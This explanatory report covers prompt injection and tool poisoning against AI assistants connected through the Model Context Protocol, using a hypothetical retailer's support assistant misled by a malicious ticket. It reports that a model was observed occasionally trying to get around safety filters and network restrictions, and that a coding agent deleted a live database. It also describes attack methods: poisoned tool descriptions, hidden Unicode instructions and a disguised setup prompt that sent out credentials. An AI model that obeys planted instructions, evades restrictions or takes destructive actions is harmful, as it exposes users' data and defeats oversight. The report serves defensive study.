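The ten lookups succeed as before, because the token is valid and covers them. An investigator will later have a better log.

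Enterprise-managed authorization doesn't change this. It controls whether Dana may connect the assistant to the customer server, and with which scopes. According to an InfoQ article reproduced on the website TraeAI, the scheme doesn't inspect traffic once the client has its token, and the official guide warns against mistaking it for authorization of individual actions.

A valid token establishes that the assistant may read customer records for Dana. It leaves open whether reading these ten serves her request.

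## How often do models misuse their tools?

Published attack success rates for models with tools, meaning the share of test attempts in which the attacker achieved his goal, range from zero to more than 70%. The rates depend on the model, the attack, the number of tries the attacker gets and what the researchers count as the goal, so none of them gives the probability that the attack in ticket 4907 would work on the retailer's assistant.

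### Does MCP itself make attacks more likely to succeed?

Planted text can mislead a model with or without MCP, so researchers have to run the same attacks both ways to find out whether the protocol makes the problem worse.

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested 847 attack scenarios, adapting 710 from two existing benchmarks and writing the other 137 themselves. They ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with five MCP servers, which covered files, code repositories, a database, Slack and some unusual uses of the protocol. They compared these runs with others in which the models called equivalent functions directly. The attacker could control one server or plant text in content that a server fetched, but couldn't alter the model or the host.

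| Attack | Direct function calls | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in fetched content | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| One server influencing the use of another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| A server's own request to the host's model | No equivalent | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

On these figures, MCP doubles the attacker's success rate, but the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. The abstract gives an increase of 23–41%, while the increases in the table start at 16.6 percentage points. Another passage gives an increase of 7 to 15 points for existing benchmark scenarios. The overall rate for MCP also seems to include the attacks that have no non-MCP equivalent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the comparison with an MCP average of 53.7%, which is the simple mean of the other three attacks, and limits the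 results to the set-ups tested.

It is also unclear why planted text should work so much better over MCP. The model receives tool definitions and results only as text, and a host that calls functions directly can give it the same text. Maloyan and Namiot kept the tools, attack texts and prompting the same, but don't isolate what else could account for the difference.

MCP gives attackers some routes that direct calls lack. Through a feature called sampling, a server can request text from the host's model and label the request as coming from the user. None of the three hosts that Maloyan and Namiot examined marked such requests for the user. MCP also brings in tool descriptions from outside developers and makes it easy to connect more servers. When an attacker controlled one server, the attack success rate was 47.8% if that server was the only one connected and 78.3% if it was one of five.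 The experiment had no comparison without MCP, though, and five sets of tools would probably help an attacker under any protocol.

Other research suggests that the model is the main factor. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a study that found significant differences between models but not between scaffolds, the software that runs a model and passes on its tool calls. In another study it cites, the scaffold accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in results. Both studies compared scaffolds with each other, not MCP with direct calls, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of MCP.

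About a quarter of these attacks succeeded without MCP, so tool access alone is enough to make them possible. MCP probably adds some risk by connecting more servers and bringing in text from more authors. But Maloyan and Namiot's comparison is too unreliable to show how much, and it used models from 2024 and the December 2024 specification.

### What counts as a success?

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, connected seven AI applications to a malicious server in November 2025. They tried four attacks through poisoned tool descriptions: reading secret files, logging the user's activity, creating a phishing link and running a script from the internet. The attack texts were the same for every application.

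For each combination, the testers made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. They called the result unsafe if the attack finished undetected, partial if it ran with warnings or limits, and safe if the application prevented it. Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. The attack success rate is therefore 18%, or 43% if partial results count. The paper doesn't state how often the testers tried each combination, so some results might have been different on another attempt.

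Cursor accounts for four of the five unsafe results. The fifth came from Cline, a coding assistant, which ran a remote script when explicitly told to. The description suggests that the user gave the instruction, and if so, the result is weak evidence about poisoned tools. Some of the safe results are also weak evidence of safety. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the phishing test because, according to the researchers, a text terminal can't show the kind of link the test used.

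Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. But Cursor ran with its default selection of several models, while most of the other applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Cursor's poor results could come from the models, the application or both. The researchers themselves credit the model for refusing to read the secret files in Claude Desktop, Cline and another assistant called Continue.

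A much larger test shows how far the definition of success can move a result. Shaikh (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, combined 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, with real tool calls. The attacker could write tool descriptions, schemas and responses. The attack succeeded in 2,113 cases, a rate of 22.9%, but these successes differ in how far the attack got:

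| Strongest evidence of success | Share of successes | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model called the attacker's tool | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| Something contacted the attacker's address | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The secret verifiably reached the attacker | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The last column multiplies each share by 22.9%, the overall rate at which models obeyed a poisoned tool. The attacker provably got a secret 2.8% of the time, about an eighth as often. Some of the other successful attacks could have done harm without stealing a secret.

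### What has changed since 2025?

An earlier benchmark, *MCPTox* (2025), tested poisoned tool descriptions on 20 AI agents, using 45 real servers with 353 tools. Huang and colleagues count 1,312 malicious cases, while *Weighing the Envelope* gives 1,348. The attack success rate reached 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. More capable models were often easier to exploit.

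*MCPSecBench*, also from 2025, covered a wider range of attacks on Claude Desktop, Cursor and ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues count 15 attack types in it, and Maloyan and Namiot count 17. The later test by Huang and colleagues covers more applications but only tool poisoning.

The 72.8% figure is for the most vulnerable model in one test, while Shaikh's 22.9% is an average from another, so the difference between them doesn't show that models have improved. Running the same test on successive models gives better evidence of change.

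Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test in which an attacker tries to make the model take harmful actions, such as leaking private data, destroying data or moving money. The security company Gray Swan built the test with Anthropic, other AI developers and government institutes in the UK and US. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools. The 1,130 attacks Anthropic used came from a competition and had worked well across several models.

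A single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 0.5% of cases and against Opus 5 in 0.2%. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 5.5% and 2.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15, hardly better than the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. These results call for some caution because Anthropic ran the comparison itself. However, it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the public services it used to test the others may have had some.

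OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests rank the GPT-5.6 models differently. In Anthropic's comparison, Terra and Luna were more vulnerable than Sol, at 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's average rates for instructions hidden in outside content as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which did best. The gaps in OpenAI's results are small, and the two tests used different attacks, so neither ranking is safe to rely on for a different set of tools.

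The same article shows why a company should check where the attack text came from. Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker typed directly into the chat. Its failure rate was about 75 times higher for hidden instructions, which an assistant that reads tickets is exposed to.

In *MCPTox*, stronger models were often easier to exploit, but this doesn't always hold for newer models. Opus 5 is more capable and more resistant than Opus 4.8. However, the low rates on Gray Swan's benchmark may not carry over to tool poisoning, because the benchmark hides its instructions in tool results, and a model has more reason to follow a tool description.

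### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses prewritten attack texts without changing them. It is easy to repeat and lets researchers compare models, but the attacks become outdated. Developers can train their models to resist known wording, and a model can then do well on the test while remaining vulnerable to a new approach. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

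In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the existing benchmark cases that the researchers selected succeeded against a recent model. They then generated new cases with particular combinations of properties, and 17.5% of those succeeded when no defence was in place. A company that had seen only the first result might have thought the model was immune. The exact rate is uncertain because all the reported success rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of only 40 cases.

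Those new cases still did not change once the researchers had written them. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the model or the defence responds and changes the attack. The man with ticket 4907 could do this crudely by reading the reply, rewording his instructions and opening another ticket. A better-equipped attacker could use a second model to generate and test hundreds of versions.

Adaptive tests don't always produce high attack success rates. Anthropic's system card lists its browser tests under adaptive attacks, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, as this type of attack worked well on earlier models, but it applies to Anthropic's own browser software. The retailer's assistant has different tools and a different host.

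Whether an attack succeeds can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

### One attempt or a hundred?

Suppose each malicious ticket has a 1% chance of misleading the retailer's assistant, and the result of one ticket has no effect on the others. A single ticket fails with probability 0.99. All of 100 tickets fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

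1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A low success rate per attempt therefore gives little protection if outsiders can send as many tickets as they like.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but published results suggest they aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's rates for one, ten and 100 attempts against that model. The table compares these rates and those from the other repeated tests with what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt.

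| Model | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

(The 63% for Opus 4.5 matches the worked example only by coincidence, since its rate for one attempt is almost five times higher.)

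The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, probably because the rate for one attempt is an average over easy and hard scenarios. In an extreme case, a model might always fall for the attack in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. Its average rate would be 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100 attempts in each scenario, because repeating the attack wouldn't help in the 99 scenarios where it never works.

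Real attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed with the fiftieth ticket than with the first. But fifty strange tickets from one customer might make someone at the retailer suspicious.

Attempts against different companies aren't independent. If a hundred companies use the same model and host, a text that misleads one company's assistant will probably mislead many of the others, and one that fails may fail everywhere. An attacker can test wording on his own copy of the assistant and use only what works.

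If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

### How scoring and test data affect the results

Tests of defences also have problems. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined the individual decisions of CASCADE, a detector they had built. It reads text before it reaches the host, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Their test set had 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious.

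In the version without an AI reviewer, the result depends almost entirely on how one counts referrals:

| What counts as detection | Malicious texts detected | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A block or a referral | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Only a block | 0.80% | 1.51% |

Both rows describe the same run, so a developer could accurately advertise either the 94.77% or the 1.51%. A reader couldn't tell from either figure that the detector referred 68.5% of all texts to a person. The retailer would have a smaller share of its tickets referred, because 70% of the test texts were attacks and most real tickets aren't. But the detector also referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless texts, and at that rate someone would have to read about one in ten harmless tickets.

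The test data also made the detector look better than it was. About two thirds of the texts consisted of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers, four of which held only malicious texts and one only harmless texts. A rule that checked only the wrapper would detect 72.84% of all malicious texts with no false alarms. CASCADE's separate rule engine, which has 93 patterns, detected 61.05%.

When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş kept only distinct texts without wrappers, the detection rate fell from 94.77% to 85.84% and the false alarm rate rose from 11.70% to 21.13%. Even these results may overstate the detector's accuracy, because it compares each text with a set of reference examples, and 73% of those examples also appeared in the test.

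The researchers published these faults in their own work. The audit covers one detector, so it can't show how common such faults are, but other developers also build their own test sets and choose their own scoring rules, so they could make similar mistakes. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines a related fault, where the researchers' label for a test run partly determines the outcome they report. For example, a test might count every call to a server labelled malicious as a successful attack, even if the call did no harm. Repeating the test could produce the same wrong result.

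### Misuse without an attacker

A model can misuse its tools even when nobody is trying to mislead it. The retailer's assistant might confuse two customers with the same name and email one of them the other's address. It might also do more than it was asked, such as by replying to a customer when the employee wanted only a summary of the ticket. If a model's tools can delete or overwrite records, a mistake can destroy data, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database.

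Attack success rates don't measure how often models misuse their tools when no one is attacking them. Task completion rates don't either, because an agent that fails a task may simply have given up, and one that completes it may also have done something the task didn't require. In one of Maloyan and Namiot's experiments, for example, agents completed 94.2% of their tasks under MCP's default settings, but that figure doesn't show whether they misused their tools.

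When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5, it found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. Each time, the model was trying to complete the user's task. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

That is a low rate, but one task can take many completions. The kettle request took seven, six for tool calls and one for the final answer. If the retailer handled 1,000 such tickets a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 0.7 attempts a day, or about five a week. The real number could be much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and answering tickets probably gives a model fewer reasons to get around a restriction than Anthropic's internal work does. But the rate leaves out any attempts the monitoring missed, and it doesn't cover mistakes such as emailing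 the wrong customer with the same name.

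## Why is an MCP connection harder to review than an API integration?

Before a company connects two systems, someone usually checks what the connection can do and approves it. A reviewer can learn almost everything the late-parcel program will do by reading its code and its account's permissions, but could read every document about the support assistant and still not know which calls it will make.

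*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a shift from static integrations that developers control to dynamic ones that users direct. It adds that existing frameworks for managing AI risk don't yet cover the new threats in detail. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that companies have adopted the protocol faster than its security model has developed.

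| What the reviewer asks | Late-parcel program | Support assistant over MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who calls? | One program with one service account | A host acting for many employees, with their credentials or a shared one |
| Which operations? | The three calls in the code | Every tool the servers list when the host asks |
| In what order? | The order in the code | Any order the model chooses |
| With what data? | The customer number from the ticket | Any arguments that fit the schema, taken from anything in the context |
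| What can change after approval? | The program's code and the APIs it calls | Those, plus the tool descriptions, the set of servers and the model |
| How can testers check it? | Run each branch of the code with known data | Run many cases and estimate a failure rate |
| What does the log prove? | Which call the program made, and the code shows why | Which call the host sent, but not which text prompted it |

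The middle column is slightly oversimplified. A supplier can change the API behind a conventional program without warning, and few companies read a supplier's code. But if the ticket system starts adding an extra sentence to each ticket, the late-parcel program ignores it because none of its code uses it, while the assistant reads the sentence and may act on it.

### Tools that the host discovers at run time

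To learn which tools the assistant has, the reviewer must request a list from each server. That list can change over time and differ between accounts, but since July 2026 it no longer differs between connections, according to the protocol's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The official MCP registry, a public catalogue where developers publish servers, is little help in spotting changes to a server's tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the registry, with 72,606 version records. The registry's format has no place for tool definitions, so none of these records contains one, and a developer can rewrite every tool description without the change appearing there.

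Kraishan found that 51.1% of the servers with more than one published version had changed what they advertise, but those servers make up only about 21% of the registry. The most common change was to the server's own description, which is at most 100 characters long, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), and is separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads. The same study followed the registry for 89 days and found that 75.2% of servers never changed.

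About 370 servers made a rarer but more important change: they kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

A tool's behaviour can also change while its server's version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical test calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools drifted from their original answers, though no server's version number changed. Some of this drift is harmless, since a tool that reports current conditions should give new answers. But another tool, which makes recommendations about Amazon's cloud service, gave answers that differed more and more from its original ones.

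A new version of an MCP server can also change what an existing call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a request to GitHub's MCP server to create a repository, specifying only its name. Version 1.3 creates a public repository, while version 1.4 creates a private one. The new default is safer, but if the operator goes back to version 1.3 after a fault, a call that the model wrote for version 1.4 will create a public repository.

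Defaults change in conventional APIs too, but a developer can write "private" into the code once and the program will send it every time. With MCP, the model generates each call and may leave it out.

### Reading descriptions as if they were code

The definition of `read_ticket` includes an instruction to use the tool before answering a customer. Suppose its developer changes this to "before answering any question about a customer". The assistant might then start opening tickets when an employee wants only a phone number. No one can tell from the wording whether it will, so the reviewer has to run the model with the other servers' descriptions in its context and observe what it does.

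The reviewer may also see less text than the model receives. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines instructions written in characters that screens normally don't display. Someone could approve a harmless-looking sentence without seeing the hidden instructions it contains. The safe course is to inspect the raw text from the server and repeat the check whenever the text changes, because the protocol doesn't require a host to ask for approval again.

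Automated scanners can check thousands of servers, but their warnings are poor evidence. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky in *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026), so a reviewer learns almost nothing from a warning. Fewer than half of the alerts in a manually checked sample were correct, and the scanners often disagreed with one another.

Kraishan measured his own scanner's accuracy in the same way. Of the findings he checked, 56% were real overall, but only 17% were real for command injection, where outside input can end up in a system command. The scanner found no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers whose code he could fetch. This suggests that blatant poisoning like that in the demonstrations is rare in the registry, though the scanner would miss disguised instructions and any that a remote server adds only while running.

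### Who is behind the server's address?

In October 2026, OX Security described its survey of 15,465 registry entries. OX sells security software, and its account, *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), is a contributed article in The Hacker News that also promotes the company's full report and a webinar. OX writes that the entries came from five registries, while Infosecurity Magazine names three.

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 5,095 hostnames, the names by which clients find servers on the internet. They found:

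- 15.6% led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia.
- 2.3%, or about 117, no longer led anywhere. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.
- 0.45%, or about 23, went through services that people use to make a personal computer reachable from the internet.

The six expired domains are the clearest problem. Anyone who buys one receives requests from any assistant that still has the old address in its settings, and can respond with new tools. A reviewer who approved the server a year ago did so when it belonged to someone else.

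The figure for foreign servers is less informative, because location isn't a weakness in itself and most of the other 84.4% would also be foreign to a French retailer. Location matters to a company that must keep customer data in certain countries, because MCP has no field for a server's region and an operator can move a server later. The same is true of an ordinary web API.

The survey counts catalogue entries, so it can't show how many companies use these servers. OX Security also overstates when it claims to have found no review in the marketplaces. OX reported that in its own earlier test, nine of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, but GitHub's blocked it.

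A remote server can run entirely different code from what is in its public repository, so a reviewer who reads the repository sees only what the developer chose to publish.

### Approving a combination

MCP servers that share a model affect each other, so a reviewer has to consider them together. A reviewer can assess conventional API integrations one at a time because separate programs rarely interact.

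Suppose one reviewer approved the customer server and a colleague approved the office server six months later. Each looked safe alone, but nobody reviewed the two together. The number of possible flows from tools that read data to tools that send it grows much faster than the number of tools, and the number of server combinations grows faster still. Twenty approved servers form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of any size.

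A company can't test a million sets of servers, but it can limit which sets it allows. The retailer could approve the support assistant with exactly three servers and review it again before anyone adds a fourth. This gives up some of the convenience that made MCP attractive, because an employee who wants another connection has to wait.

### A new model behind the same code

The assistant's provider can replace the underlying model without changing any server, token or integration code. The new model may choose different tools, even though the tool descriptions are the same.

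A new model often resists attacks better than the old one, as Claude Opus 5 did in Anthropic's tests of planted text. But the reviewer also approved other behavior, which might change too. The new model might look up more records before answering, or try another tool where the old one would have stopped and asked.

The retailer can ask for a fixed model version and change it only after testing. That gives the reviewer some control over when the model changes, but providers eventually retire old models.

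Behaviour can also vary without an update. The NSA gives the example of a travel assistant that receives the same request twice, and connects it to an earlier email about a holiday in one case but treats it as new in the other. The agency warns that an attacker can prepare the context in advance to get the result they want. Passing a test in a fresh conversation is therefore weak evidence of how the assistant will behave in a long one.

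### What 300 clean runs can show

The late-parcel program might have three branches, for tickets with an order, tickets without one, and tickets missing a customer number. A tester who runs each branch and sees the right calls can expect the same calls next week. With the assistant, the same ticket can lead to different calls on different runs, so the tester has to estimate how often the assistant makes the wrong ones.

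Suppose the retailer tries the assistant on 300 sample tickets, and it never makes an improper call. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The retailer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure in the 300 runs would have raised the limit to about 1.6%. For any large number of clean runs *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*:

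| Clean runs | Failure rate below about | Failures this allows at 1,000 tickets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 1 every ten days |

At two minutes per run, a person would need 1,000 hours to check the runs in the last row. A script can catch an email to an unknown address, but it can't easily determine whether the model needed a particular customer's record.

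These limits hold only for tickets like the ones in the test. Running one ticket 300 times tests only that ticket. A sample from October provides little information about the gift voucher questions that customers ask in January, or about tickets in a language the sample didn't include.

They don't hold against an attacker, who chooses his tickets because they are unusual. If one in every 100,000 wordings of a malicious ticket would mislead the assistant, a tester who tries 300 at random has about a 0.3% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can keep searching until he finds one. The retailer should hire people to search the same way, but if they find nothing, a wording that works may still exist.

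The result also applies only to the configuration tested. If the retailer changes the model, a tool description or the set of servers, it is using an assistant that the 300 runs didn't test. The retailer should therefore keep the sample tickets and rerun them automatically after each change. This won't prove that the new configuration is safe, but it should catch a large change for the worse.

### A valid call with no visible cause

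Under the best identity arrangement, the retailer's combined log of the attack through ticket 4907 would begin like this:

```text
10:14:02  support-assistant for dana  read_ticket   ticket_id=4907
10:14:05  support-assistant for dana  get_customer  customer_id=20318
10:14:06  support-assistant for dana  get_customer  customer_id=20319
```

Every line in the log records a valid call and the person it was for. With a conventional program, an investigator could trace a log entry to the line of code that made the call. Here, some text in the model's context caused the call, and the log doesn't show which text. It could be Dana's request, the ticket, an internal document or a tool description.

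If the host saved the whole context, the investigator can read every text that might have prompted the call. In this case, the paragraph asking for ten customer records would stand out. The cause is harder to identify when two or three texts could each explain the call, or when the model made a mistake. Asking the model why it made the call doesn't settle the question, because the model generates its answer afterward, and that answer may be plausible but wrong.

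A better method is to repeat the request, say 20 times with the suspicious paragraph and 20 times without it. If the lookups appear in most of the runs with the paragraph and in none of the runs without it, the paragraph very probably caused them. This works only while the same model version is available and someone has kept the tool results.

The NSA recommends logging every call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. It can confirm that ticket 4907 still reads as it did at the time of the call, but it can't restore a paragraph that someone has since deleted. Storing the full text would preserve the evidence, but it would also give the retailer a second copy of its customers' data to protect.

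Some of the difficulty is shrinking. Olvera quotes Jason Keirstead's 2025 warning that identity tracing would be "a total disaster" at a company whose 100,000 employees all use AI over MCP. According to Jaiswal, the July 2026 revision documents a standard way to pass a trace identifier with each request. The retailer can use it to see that thirteen calls on three servers belonged to one piece of work, but not to see which sentence set off the tenth lookup.

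### The NSA's guidance

The NSA attributes much of the risk to how companies and developers implement the protocol, and it thinks the specification leaves too many decisions to them.

On access control, it observes that many implementations have no authentication, and that the others often don't separate permission to read a record from permission to change or delete it. MCP also has no way for the client and server to exchange a user's role when they connect, so the protocol can't be used to identify Dana as a trainee. A reviewer therefore has to check the access limits on each server.

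The agency criticizes approvals because a server can gain new capabilities or reach new data after the first one, often without anyone asking the user again. A service that was harmless when reviewed could later open sensitive resources "without triggering any review".

OX has since demonstrated a related problem in Claude Code with an old model, Haiku 3.5. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a malicious server requested a harmless file and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file of secrets and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that the option works as documented. The test shows that one click can expose files other than the one the user was asked about, though a newer model might have refused the second request.

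The NSA finds that many MCP implementations log little or no data. It wants companies to be able to trace a sequence of actions across sessions and feed the logs into their existing monitoring.

The guidance's most useful advice is about trust between components. It tells companies to put agents, models, servers and users in separate trust zones, and to treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even when the tool has passed a review. It also suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that the same assistant doesn't connect to both a public weather service and health records. For the retailer, this means reviewing the connections between servers as carefully as the servers themselves.

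The NSA also advises companies to apply their strictest code audit to MCP servers, run the servers themselves where possible, keep an inventory that lists each server's version, and scan their networks for unapproved servers.

The document draws on the November 2025 specification, so its remarks about sessions are out of date, although authorization is still optional. Its claim that MCP reverses the usual pattern, in which clients request data from servers, doesn't hold for ordinary tool use. In the kettle request, for example, the client sends a request and the server responds, as with an API.

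### How Microsoft reviews its servers

Microsoft has described how it reviews MCP servers for its own staff. A server's owner first declares, in what Microsoft calls the contract, which actions the server offers, which data it touches, how callers log in and where it runs. Reviewers then check the server's files, the scopes of its tokens and the list of outside software it contains against the contract.

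They then connect to the server as a client would. They record the tool descriptions it returns, compare them with the contract, try prompt injection and tool poisoning, and confirm that destructive actions require consent. The company adds the server to its catalogue only after security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews.

This review differs from an ordinary integration review mainly because it continues after approval, so it can catch later changes in tool descriptions and model output. At each connection, clients compare the current tool descriptions with the approved ones and block the call if they differ. Microsoft also fixes model versions and checks for changes in output after an update.

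Some of what Microsoft describes is still planned. It says it is "working toward" logging calls from end to end, and finding unknown servers on employees' machines is also a goal. It recommends a gateway for every remote server, then claims there are no direct calls. It reports faster reviews and fewer unapproved servers but gives no figures, and it sells several of the products it mentions. Its account is a good checklist for a company designing its own review, but it doesn't include how many bad servers the process catches.

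### The case for one standard

The late-parcel program is easy to review because it is small and its code is at hand, so this comparison may seem unfair to someone who has reviewed conventional integrations. A large company may have hundreds of such programs, in several languages, with different log formats and owners who left years ago. Even if each one is easy to understand, the company may not know how many it has.

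A common protocol helps with review because it replaces many custom connectors. Every server describes its tools in the same format, so one script can list them all each night and report what has changed. A gateway can apply one set of rules to all remote traffic and keep one log.

TechInformed reports that Google Cloud offers access controls and audit logs for its remote MCP servers, and that GitHub lets companies switch MCP on or off for staff using Copilot. A company that found a dangerous server could block it for everyone at the gateway, whereas before it might have had to find and edit dozens of programs.

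This is a strong argument, and it answers many of the difficulties of keeping track of connections. It does much less for the difficulties that come from the model:

| Difficulty | What a common standard and a gateway change |
|---|---|
| Finding every connection | Much easier for remote servers, but local ones don't pass through the gateway |
| Learning which tools exist | Easier, because all servers list them in one format |
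| Noticing a changed description | Largely solved if software compares each list with the approved one |
| Collecting the logs | Largely solved for traffic through the gateway |
| Predicting what a description will make the model do | Unchanged |
| Judging a combination of servers | The company can see and limit the combinations, but must still judge them |
| Dealing with a model update | The company can schedule new tests, but can't skip them |
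| Finding the text that prompted a call | Unchanged, unless the host also saves the context |

Even the gains in the first four rows depend on people using the common route. The organisation that Kumar and colleagues described had many MCP servers, but its logins and logs stayed incompatible until it added a gateway.

Standardisation also makes it easier to connect the next system. One pattern can give access to many systems, which Swetha Kumar, a security engineer at Microsoft, calls "a win and a risk". When each connector took a developer several weeks, the work involved limited the number of combinations. If an administrator can add a server in an afternoon, the reviewer has more to review, even with better tools.

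## Which safeguards still work when the model has been misled?

However resistant the retailer's model is, some malicious ticket may eventually mislead it. The model then asks for ten strangers' records, and other safeguards determine whether it gets them. These safeguards differ mainly in who or what makes the decision:

| Safeguard | What decides | How it can fail during an attack |
|---|---|---|
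| Model training, warnings in the prompt | The same model | Planted text has already misled it |
| Injection filters, automatic approval of calls | Another model | It may miss the attack too |
| Approval prompts | A person | She may not see or understand the important detail |
| Narrow tools, limited credentials, sandboxes, outbound limits, gateways | Rules in ordinary software | The rules may allow more than their author realised |

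### Model training and injection filters

Training and filters make misuse less frequent, and the retailer should use both. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It stops about 83% of actions that go further than the user wanted and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

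Both methods depend on recognising something suspicious. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this by tricking a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so there was no planted text for a filter to detect. Anthropic concludes that the only dependable defence here is to limit which files the agent can read and where it can send data.

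### What an approval prompt can stop

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that applications show users which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and ask for confirmation. They should also display a call's arguments before sending it, so that the user can see what data the call would send.

Even a complete display may not help Dana. She can't tell from a prompt for `get_customer` with the number 20318 that the record belongs to someone other than the customer who opened ticket 4907. The host would have to look up the number and warn her of the mismatch, but if it can do that, it might as well block the call.

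The number of prompts is a problem too. At 1,000 tickets a day and six calls per ticket, approving every call would mean 6,000 prompts a day, or 150 for each of forty employees. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention as they saw more. That approval rate doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since most of the requests were presumably harmless.

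As a first remedy, Anthropic reduced the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. It did this by running commands in a sandbox, where they can change files only in the project folder and have no network access by default, and letting most of them run there without a prompt.

A lasting permission also reduces approval prompts, but it does so by removing the check. In OX Security's test of "always allow", approval for one harmless file also covered a file of secrets. Anthropic's reply is public only in OX's summary, which Infosecurity Magazine quotes. Anthropic reportedly said that this is the documented behaviour and that the model's detection of malicious content is a best-effort measure, "not a security boundary". By that account, a newer model cannot be relied on to refuse the request for the secrets file.

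Anthropic's reply is reasonable for users who have read the documentation. But someone who clicks "always allow" while looking at one file name may think she is allowing only that file. Hosts could limit lasting permissions to a particular folder, recipient or ticket, and end them when the task ends. Dana could then let the assistant reread ticket 4907 as often as needed and still get a prompt about customer 20318.

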